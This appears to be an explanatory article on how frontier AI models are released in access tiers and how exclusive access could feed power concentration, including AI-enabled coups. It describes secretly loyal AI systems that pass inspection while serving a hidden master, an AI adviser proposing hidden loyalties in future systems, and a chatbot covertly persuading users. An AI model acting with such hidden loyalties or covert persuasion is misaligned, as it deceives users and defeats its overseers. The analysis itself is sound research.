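# Tiers of access to frontier AI models, from developer staff to the general public

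## What makes up a tier of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build such models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rarely release a new one to everyone at once. Their own staff use it first, followed by government testers, selected outside organisations, paying customers and the general public. These groups often face different limits on what the model will do for them, and some models never get past the first few groups. An access tier is a group of users who get the same model version on the same terms at the same time. Tiers affect the distribution of power because someone who can use a capability that rivals and overseers lack may be able to use that head start to gain influence over them.

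### From training to release

A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Weights represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review by an international group of experts. A neural network is the layered arrangement of simple calculations that produces the model's answers. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

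Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, they run enormous quantities of text, images and other data through the network and adjust the weights each time it predicts wrongly. In post-training, they use chosen examples and rewards to adjust the weights further, until the model follows instructions, works through long tasks and refuses certain requests. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout this process. Each checkpoint is a model that someone can run, so a company's staff can use a model well before the company chooses the version it will sell.

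Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with certain requests or reveal that someone tried. Refusals learned in post-training are part of the model's weights, while a classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers for content such as instructions on making a weapon. Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time in tests. A reduced-safeguard version is the same model with some or all of these safeguards removed.

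The developer's own staff may already be using a model for real work before its release, which is called internal deployment. Staff, government bodies and outside evaluators also test the model for dangerous abilities. In a limited release, the developer gives access to a chosen set of outsiders. In a general release, it gives access to anyone who accepts the terms and, usually, pays. Most outsiders use a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. They have no access to the weights, which stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Some developers instead publish the weights for download, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

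Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went through the later steps in two weeks. On 28 October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as Google's strongest model. At that point only a select group of cybersecurity defenders could use it (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026). On 10 November Google opened it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Consumers needed a subscription to a plan that starts at $100 a month, and to use the model in Google Search they also had to be adults in a supported country and stay within a daily limit. Developers paid by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Strictly speaking, the general release created at least two tiers, because these groups got the same model on different terms.

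### The parts of access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "release" for the decision to make a model or one of its components available, and "access" for whether people can use it in practice. Access depends on hardware and money, on how easy the software is to use, and on whether the model handles the user's language and type of material. A comparison of tiers also has to consider several other factors, each of which can change independently: how early users get access, which version and safeguards they get, how much computing power is available, whether they can alter the model or hold its weights, who monitors their use, and who knows that the model exists.

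Earlier access often means a worse version of the model. A customer who buys the model after release may well get a better one than the employee who tried a checkpoint midway through post-training. The version also includes what the developer has connected to the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a model inside a company could have permission to read the company's code, start experiments on its chips and save changes to its software. An outsider who uses the same weights through a chat window, without those permissions, has a much weaker tool.

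Tiers of access can differ in their safeguards alone. Stix and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with every request and use in their own research but do not offer to the public. Some outsiders also get models with fewer safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for vetted partners (outside organisations that a developer chooses to receive a model early or with fewer safeguards). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

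Computing power is part of a tier of access, but it is easy to overlook because a model's test scores are the same however many copies are running. Suppose two people use the same model on the same day with the same safeguards. The first has a subscription that allows twenty questions an hour. At 2,000 tokens an answer, she gets at most 40,000 tokens an hour, which is more than she can read. The second runs a thousand copies at once, each writing 100,000 tokens an hour, for a total of 100 million, or 2,500 times as much. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $20 per million output tokens from 1 December 2026 (double the launch price that Keverenge reported), so he pays about $2,000 an hour, plus the cost of input. She can ask how to look for flaws in a piece of software, while he can assign a copy to every file of a large program, have other copies check the findings, and leave them all running overnight.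 His advantage shrinks for work that can't be divided into parallel pieces, such as a single hard question of judgement, where the thousandth copy may add nothing.

Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated what it took in early 2025 to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on one's own premises. A compressed version needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, for a total of $200,000, not including the servers. At full precision and with the longest inputs, the model needed twelve chips, for $300,000. Renting chips from a cloud company avoids the upfront cost, and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones can run on a personal computer, though they are somewhat less capable.

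Having the weights gives a user more control over the model. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a model is both a tool and information, a file that people can copy and inspect. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane distinguishes two kinds of control that a developer can keep this way. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the use controls by changing the model or building their own version. For instance, a customer may be able to fine-tune a model, or train it further on data they choose, but only through the developer's API, where the developer can permit some changes and block others. A user with the weights can fine-tune away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot take back the file the way it can close an account.

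Shevlane thinks a developer cannot publish a file that is good only for harmless uses, and gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot. Its makers at Microsoft worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had a fully working chatbot, while the rest had one that produced nothing. Sharing a file with a trusted few is not much safer. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked twelve days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

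Whoever runs a model is in a position to monitor its use. A developer that uses its own model monitors itself. A company that serves a model through an API can log requests, slow down heavy users and block those who break its rules. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody else monitors it unless the owner wants them to. This is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits such as keeping sensitive data on an organisation's own premises, working offline, and inspecting and adapting the model for the organisation's own security work.

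A model's existence is the hardest thing for outsiders to check. At the most closed point of Solaiman's scale, only a select group within the developer knows about a system, even after its training is complete. In a milder case, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. People who do not know about a model cannot ask to test it and will not know to prepare for others' use of it. Stix and colleagues expect more of this secrecy, because a company benefits from hiding its progress if it believes that the first to reach some level of AI will take the whole market.

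### The tiers and their order

The table gives the usual arrangement at the end of 2026.

| Tier | What its members get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Whatever versions the company lets them use, which can include unfinished checkpoints and reduced-safeguard versions | From training onward |
| Government testers and outside evaluators | Use of the model for testing, with or without safeguards | Usually shortly before release |
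| Vetted partners | An early model or a reduced-safeguard version, often for a set purpose such as finding software flaws | Before general release, or instead of it |
| Military and intelligence customers | Models under negotiated contracts, whose terms can differ from the public ones | Depends on the contract |
| Paying businesses and developers | The finished model with its safeguards, through an API, in amounts that depend mainly on budget | At general release |
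| Consumers | The same model or a weaker one in an app, with usage limits | At general release for dearer plans, often later for cheaper ones |
| Open-weight users | The weights themselves, to alter and run unobserved | When a developer publishes them, typically months after closed models reach the same level |

The rows are ordered roughly from earliest access to latest, but this order is a poor guide to who has the fewest limits. Open-weight users get access last but can remove every safeguard. A government tester may get a model before any customer, but only to test it briefly, while a business that gets access weeks later can run a thousand copies for its own purposes. The order also varies between models. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the US government had approved under Executive Order 14409 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved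 partners in restricted preview*). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with no plan to release it generally.

Some rows also contain more than one tier. Stix and colleagues distinguish three possible tiers within a developer's staff: the whole company, selected teams, and a handful of leaders. Anthropic's programme for outside security professionals has had three levels since October 2026.

Which tiers should have access to a capability depends partly on how dangerous it is judged to be. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders an edge over attackers, sets out a range of approaches based on risk. Developers should promote access to low-risk capabilities, for instance by publishing weights or paying for adoption. They should manage access to riskier ones, controlling more precisely who gets what. They should deny access to the riskiest by default, and in the extreme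 case only the developer and governments would have the capability. Such a rule may well keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it also leaves the tool with organisations that already have a good deal of power.

### Staged release before 2026

Developers have released language models in stages since 2019. That February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by present standards, but published only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million weights, because it was concerned about fake news and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's account. OpenAI released larger sizes in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Meanwhile, four university research groups studied possible misuse, bias and ways of detecting the model's text under special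 agreements. OpenAI found little sign of misuse, though it could not have detected a capable state agency by monitoring public forums, and students had by then built similar models on their own. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and gave approved users access through an API, which Shevlane later used as an early example of "structured access". In 2023 Solaiman ranked the options on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Large companies had moved towards the closed end since GPT-2, which Solaiman argued limits misuse but concentrates power in the few firms that can afford to build such systems. Shevlane's answer to that objection is that other bodies could make the decisions about access instead of the developer, or governments could regulate those decisions.

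Between 2023 and 2025, the question of who gets access became less urgent because almost anyone could pay to use the best released models. When Solaiman and colleagues compared four of the highest-scoring language models in early 2025, two open-weight and two closed, all four were sold through an API for about $1 to $30 per million output tokens. Restricted release returned in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models until then. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats it as the consolidation of a practice that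 began with GPT-2. Both descriptions fit, the first for the previous three years and the second for the previous seven. The RUSI commentary does identify one change since 2019, when OpenAI was trying to start a discussion about common norms for release. In 2026, by its account, each company sets its own tiers case by case, the US government asks to see models before anyone else, and people excluded from a tier have no published criteria to cite and nowhere to appeal.

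## When better access gives an advantage in power

Most differences in access have little to do with political power. A company that gets a better coding model a month before its competitors may win some of their customers, but the effect usually ends there. The larger worry is power concentration, in which one person or a small group gains control over decisions that used to need the agreement or labour of many people, while everyone else loses the means to refuse, object or vote them out. This can happen overnight, as in a military coup, or over years, as when an elected president fills the courts with loyalists and then rewrites the election law.

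Exclusive access means using a capability that one's rivals and overseers cannot match at the time. Even a thousand employees of an AI company can share it, as long as no regulator, competitor or opposition party has anything as good.

### How exclusive access differs from loyal AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names exclusive access as one of three risk factors for a coup in which a small group, or even one person, uses AI to take control of a country. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and is therefore far more capable than the systems of April 2025. The other two risk factors are singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly obeys one leader, and secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. Both matter most once AI does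 the work of soldiers or officials.

Suppose a defence minister wants to overthrow the government, and the army has a large fleet of autonomous drones. With singular loyalty, the drones' official rules require them to obey the minister, so he gives the order. With secret loyalty, the drones pass every inspection and follow the general staff until the minister sends a hidden signal. With exclusive access, nobody has tampered with the drones, but the minister has a better AI adviser than anyone else. He uses it to work out which generals to win over, or how to break into the drones' control system. An inspector who examined the adviser might find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is that too few people have a model that good. The inspector would also have to check who else has one.

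Each risk factor can also lead to the others. A head of state could ask an AI adviser that only he can use how to get the army to accept AI that obeys only him. A secretly loyal model could create exclusive access by giving worse help to everyone except the person or group it serves. Davidson and colleagues combine all three risk factors in a story set in 2030. The head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. When he begins to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology, his private AI adviser suggests building a hidden loyalty to him into all future systems. Those systems later run the military's drones and tanks.

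### The argument step by step

Davidson and colleagues base their argument on what very advanced AI could do. They cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have chips capable of about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, those chips could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers, each able to do at least a month's thinking in a day. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but even a million workers would be a larger staff than most governments have.

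Such abilities are most dangerous when they are unequally shared. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had them, people could keep one another in check, and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. Their argument therefore depends on inequality, and they give two reasons to expect it.

Fewer organisations may be able to build frontier models. The largest training runs were on course to cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, AI that speeds up AI research could put the leader far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects into one. The paper acknowledges opposing forces but judges them weaker. More than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and latecomers can often copy a result cheaply or steal the model. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all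 still at the frontier.

Access may also narrow inside each organisation. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict researchers' access to versions with reduced safeguards, but a chief executive could demand an exemption to save time or avoid legal trouble, and a head of state could demand one for national security. Once AI can do the research, the human researchers will no longer need access. Those who keep it might also be able to hide what their models can do, since no rule in April 2025 required companies to tell the public about the abilities of models they used only internally.

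From there, Davidson and colleagues see several routes to power: designing and building weapons in secret, hacking the state's weapons, or outmanoeuvring opponents in ordinary politics. They find it most plausible that the person begins by seeking much less power, so whoever takes one of these routes may not have planned to.

Davidson has since been more cautious about exclusive access. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he says it is "a lot less clear" that a head of state could carry out a coup with exclusive access alone. He thinks its most obvious use would be to get loyal AI into the army and the government. He is more confident about the reverse case, because a president who can openly make the army's robots obey him has an obvious plan and needs no brilliant adviser.

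### Five conditions for an advantage

Davidson and colleagues argue, in effect, that better access gives someone an advantage in a struggle for power if five conditions all hold. They do not list the conditions in this form.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Rivals lack the capability | The opposition party buys the same model |
| Relevance | The capability matters in a struggle for power | The model is ahead only at proving theorems |
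| Duration | The lead outlasts the time needed to use it | Rivals get an equal model while the plan is still under way |
| Freedom from checks | Safeguards and monitors would neither stop nor reveal the use | The model refuses, or an independent reviewer reads the logs |
| Position | The holder has the office, money or forces to act on it | A junior engineer has a superb plan for taking over a country and nobody to carry it out |

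Whether a lead in AI access is long enough to be useful depends as much on the plan as on the lead. Suppose a weapons programme normally takes twelve months to design and six to manufacture. AI that does a month's thinking in a day cuts the design work to twelve days, but if the factories run at their usual speed, the programme still takes nearly six and a half months. A four-month lead is too short for that programme, but more than enough for a politician who wants to win a vote next week.

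How free someone is from checks depends on who does the checking. For example, logs do little to restrain a chief executive if only the chief executive's own staff can read them. A small lead can also be enough for someone who already holds power. A president who commands the army and appoints the judges may need only slightly better advice than the opposition gets, while an outsider would need a far larger advantage and perhaps a different kind of ability.

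Relevance is the condition that researchers can test most directly, and the evidence varies a great deal from one ability to another.

### Persuasion

By 2026, AI was better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, the 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them, and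 competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI moved opinion further than every human group. It beat the ordinary people by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9, the tournament's top performers by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the comparison group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

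Most of the AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it writes. The AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

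These results do not show that a privileged tier has an advantage, because ordinary customers could use the same models. Two rival parties could each have bought access to the same one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in such a contest, power could shift to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for. A supplier could have this power even if every user had the same access.

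In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a covert version of that idea. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had a normal chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

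The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the 1-point estimate runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the secret campaign may have had no effect on votes.

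The secret chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40% of users still had not seen a mention. This was even though the researchers had chosen a policy on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. A company could push harder than the researchers did, since their chatbot raised the subject at most once in a relevant session, but users would be more likely to notice. Grok's users noticed in May 2025, when the chatbot began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

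A shift of one point, if real, could decide a close election, but the supplier would have to keep the campaign going unnoticed until people voted. The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared.

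Neither experiment involved the people who matter most in a coup, such as generals and judges, who would usually hear the case from someone they know. The coaching result is the most relevant to a leader who has to speak for himself. Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, too small a change to distinguish from chance. An adviser that helps during the conversation might do more, but nobody in the experiments had one.

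### Strategic and political advice

Davidson and colleagues describe an AI adviser that could run a winning campaign, choose deals and alliances, and plan how best to take power. They say it is unclear how far AI could surpass humans at this. In the AXRP interview, Davidson expects strategic planning to arrive later than skill at coding or mathematics. A computer can check a program or a proof within seconds and use the result for training. A political plan takes months to play out, and even then it is hard to tell whether the plan caused the outcome.

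Forecasting is the nearest ability that anyone has measured well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on another set of questions, although its human forecasts date from 2024.

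Contests like these can only rank forecasters against each other. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy. Still, the ranking shows that a politician could probably get forecasts from AI that are about as good as those of a team of top professionals. Such forecasts would be useful but not superhuman, and they wouldn't be exclusive, since members of the public build many of the bots.

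A forecaster might estimate the chance that a government falls by June. A strategist also needs to know how that chance would change if the finance minister resigned on Monday, and what the prime minister would do in response. The minister will either resign or stay, so nobody can score the prediction for the case that doesn't happen. Forecasting bots get a clear result for every question, which is the feedback that Davidson thinks training for strategy lacks. Their progress may therefore make AI look closer to expert strategy than it is. Using a large team of AI advisers may not help much either. When Wilson combined all 274 bots, they lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

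### Cyber operations and weapons research

Hacking is more directly relevant because a hacker can disable or take over a machine without persuading anybody. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about someone hacking a future army of autonomous weapons. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so an attacker might need to seize only some of the weapons and disable others. They don't think this was possible in 2025, because militaries had too few autonomous weapons.

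A smaller attack could matter sooner. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a struggle over expectations. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most join whoever they think will win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the claim starts to come true as soldiers join them. On that account, cutting off an opponent's communications for a few hours could be more useful than capturing tanks.

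Claude Mythos Preview made this kind of disruption more plausible, because such a model can replace some of the skilled people a plotter would otherwise have to recruit, any of whom might refuse or talk. Anthropic's restricted release gave the owners of important software time to fix it, which weakened the attack for anyone who might try it. It also left one company to decide whose systems were important enough to protect. Even a successful attacker would still have to govern, and blacking out a capital does not give anyone the authority to do that. Hacking is therefore probably most useful to people who already hold office or command troops.

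Weapons research is the most speculative of the four abilities. Davidson and colleagues imagine AI that designs new autonomous weapons and runs the factories that make them, with no human workers to raise the alarm. A factory that makes ordinary drones might be able to switch quickly to military ones. Building weapons this way is the only one of their routes to a military coup that would work even if the state's own army had no AI weapons. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says this route depends on the more science-fiction-like claims about superintelligent AI. It also requires land, materials, electricity and several months without anyone inspecting the factories, so it is a plan for someone who is already very powerful.

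### A constitutional crisis with three kinds of access

An invented case helps show how these conditions work together. A president's term has ended, but she claims the election was invalid and stays in office. Parliament declares her removed. The outcome depends on about 400 people, including army commanders, police chiefs, judges, governors and broadcasters, most of whom want to end up on the winning side. They will decide whom to support within three days.

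Suppose first that only the president has a superhuman adviser. She can use it to work out which 40 of the 400 would bring the others with them, what each of them wants, and in what order to call them. She can also use it to draft orders that look lawful and to predict parliament's replies. Parliament's staff are doing the same work by hand and haven't slept. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest believe that everyone else has accepted the new leader. All five conditions hold here, and her lead only has to last three days. The adviser helps most when many of the 400 are undecided, and may not help at all if most are firmly against her and know that the others are too.

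If parliament has the same model but the president has a hundred times as much computing power, parliament can run 400 copies, one for each person who matters, and she can run 40,000. More computing power can make a large difference on some problems. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, whose score on a mathematics exam rose from about 20% to about 80% when it had more computing power to work through the questions. Exam questions have right answers, though, whereas the president has no sure way to tell which of a hundred appeals to the same general is best, and she can send only one or two. Her extra copies help more with following all 400 people hour by hour and noticing when one begins to waver. Parliament's job may also be simpler, because its copies mainly have to help loyal officers find out about each other before they give up. The president keeps some advantage, but probably much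 less than when parliament had no adviser. She also still commands the army, even if both sides get equal advice.

Finally, suppose that both sides have the same model and the same computing power, but parliament's version has the safeguards that ordinary customers get. An aide asks which army units could surround the parliament building, and how to get their officers to refuse the order. A plotter would ask almost the same thing, so the model declines. The president's version, supplied under a government contract, lacks that safeguard and answers. The two versions would get the same scores on nearly any test of ability, yet only the president's side gets help with the questions that decide the crisis. A safeguard against helping with coups protects the constitution only if it applies to the people in a position to carry one out, so in this case it would need to be on the president's version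 and block plans to defy the courts.

### Objections and replies

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that advice does not supply force. A general with no troops still has none, however good an AI's advice is. If Singh is right about expectations, advice can bring some force with it, because soldiers follow whoever seems to be winning. The objection is still strong for a sudden coup, and Davidson's doubts about exclusive access on its own reflect it. It is weaker for a slow takeover from within, because a sitting president already has the police, the budget and the power to appoint judges. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which went from a long-standing democracy to authoritarian rule through years of manoeuvring between the leader and his opponents. Having better advice than the other side could help at every stage of such a contest.

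People must also keep obeying after a takeover. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the officials, workers and soldiers who refuse to cooperate, but it would have to be in place throughout the government and the economy, and be loyal to the new ruler. Until then, a ruler who has only exclusive access still needs many people to be willing to work.

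Courts, newspapers and opposition parties can adapt too, by using AI themselves, learning what to look for, and demanding rules such as the wider sharing of capabilities that Davidson and colleagues propose. These defences work better against abilities that people know about, which is why concealment is so important to the argument. But knowing about an ability doesn't always protect people from it. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, telling readers that AI wrote a message has not so far made the message less persuasive.

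Davidson and colleagues accept that less wealthy groups have often matched a frontier capability within a year or two, but a temporary lead can still have lasting results. If a government uses its lead to appoint judges for life or pass a new election law, both remain in place after the opposition gets the same model. The leader might also extend the lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. Most importantly, the same delay could become a larger disadvantage if AI progress speeds up. Davidson puts a 40% chance on AI making three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after it takes over AI research completely. A rival only four months behind would then face a gap roughly like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

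## How far each tier lags behind the one above

How much a four-month delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving, so it helps to measure the delay and the difference in ability separately. The calendar lag is the time between one tier getting a capability and another tier getting an equivalent one. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the best models available to the two tiers at a given moment.

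Suppose the public always gets a company's best model three months after the staff do. The public's model then trails the staff's by whatever progress the company made in those three months. If its models gain one point a month on some test, the gap is three points. If progress speeds up to four points a month, the gap widens to twelve points, even though the wait is still three months.

Open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones at hacking, according to a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study rated models by the length of task they could complete, measured in human working time. That length has doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. At the slower pace, the lag means closed models can handle tasks about one and a half times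 as long as open-weight models can. At the faster pace, the lag equals one doubling, so closed models can handle tasks twice as long.

### From the developer's staff to the public

Outsiders can measure the lag between internal and public use only if they know both dates. In the known cases, the starting date is sometimes the end of training, sometimes the first use by staff, and sometimes an announcement, so the lags in the table are only roughly comparable.

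| Model | Start of the count | End of the count | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 218 days |
| o1 | Early internal project, November 2023 | First public version, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First staff use, 24 February 2026 | Release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
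| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | Release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Restricted release, 28 October 2026 | General release, 10 November 2026 | 13 days |

The GPT-4 figure comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI spent part of those seven months on post-training and safety testing, so its staff did not have the finished product for the whole time.

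The figure is less certain for o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris counts from November 2023 because an internal project called Q* existed by then. Early versions of Q* may have been much weaker than the model OpenAI released ten months later.

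The public may know about a model months before they can use it. OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before its customers could use it, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Rivals learned from both announcements what was possible and could start trying to match it.

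Mythos Preview has the clearest dates because Anthropic published the day it opened the model to staff. The company first spent 24 hours checking that an early version would not damage its internal systems, a step it had never taken before. It announced the restricted release six weeks later, and the public got Fable 5 nine weeks after that.

Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so in most areas the public eventually got a better model than the one Anthropic's staff started with in February. The exception was hacking, where ordinary customers still did not get Mythos-level ability on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, classifiers on the public version detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the partners' version, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage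 of a software flaw).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes one model released in two forms, both on 1 September. Partners had no head start on the public for most kinds of work. But Anthropic blocked certain biology and cybersecurity tasks in the public version, with no date for making them available, so the difference between tiers on those tasks can't be measured in days.

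### Whether the wait is getting longer

Shlegeris argues that competition has shortened the wait. He thinks OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because no competitor was close, and that it probably could not do so again. He also thinks a well-connected outsider like him would learn about as much from a job at a frontier company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a personal guess, though the median guess among the company staff he asked was similar. It covers only what insiders know, not what they can do with newer models.

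Events in April 2026 support him. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers just 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models and counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If the two are about equally capable, the public waited 58 days, not 105, for a match to what Anthropic's staff had. When a company holds back a model, its staff keep their exclusive lead only until a rival releases one as good.

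Waits could also get longer because of the winner-take-all secrecy that Stix and colleagues predict. As abilities improve, companies will probably also hold back dangerous models more often, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, however strong the competition. Shlegeris himself thinks the trend could reverse if one company pulls ahead because its AI is speeding up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release anything, and the versions it uses internally may be increasingly different from those it sells.

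Measured in days, the evidence so far favours Shlegeris, since the 105 days for Mythos Preview are about half of the 218 for GPT-4. But companies now release models much more often. Cloutier and colleagues count an average of 213 days between frontier releases from 2022 to 2024, and one release every 51 days from OpenAI and Anthropic combined since 2025. The wait for GPT-4 therefore lasted about one release interval, and the wait for Mythos Preview's successor lasted about two. If each release improved on the last by as much as it did in 2023, staff would have moved further ahead of the public even though the wait halved. But releases seven weeks apart probably bring smaller improvements, so counting releases overstates the change.

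### From closed models to open-weight models

Researchers can measure the lag of open-weight models more directly, because anyone can test them. They usually take the best open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

Epoch AI measures the lag between open-weight and closed models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model released by then and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, and the capability gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

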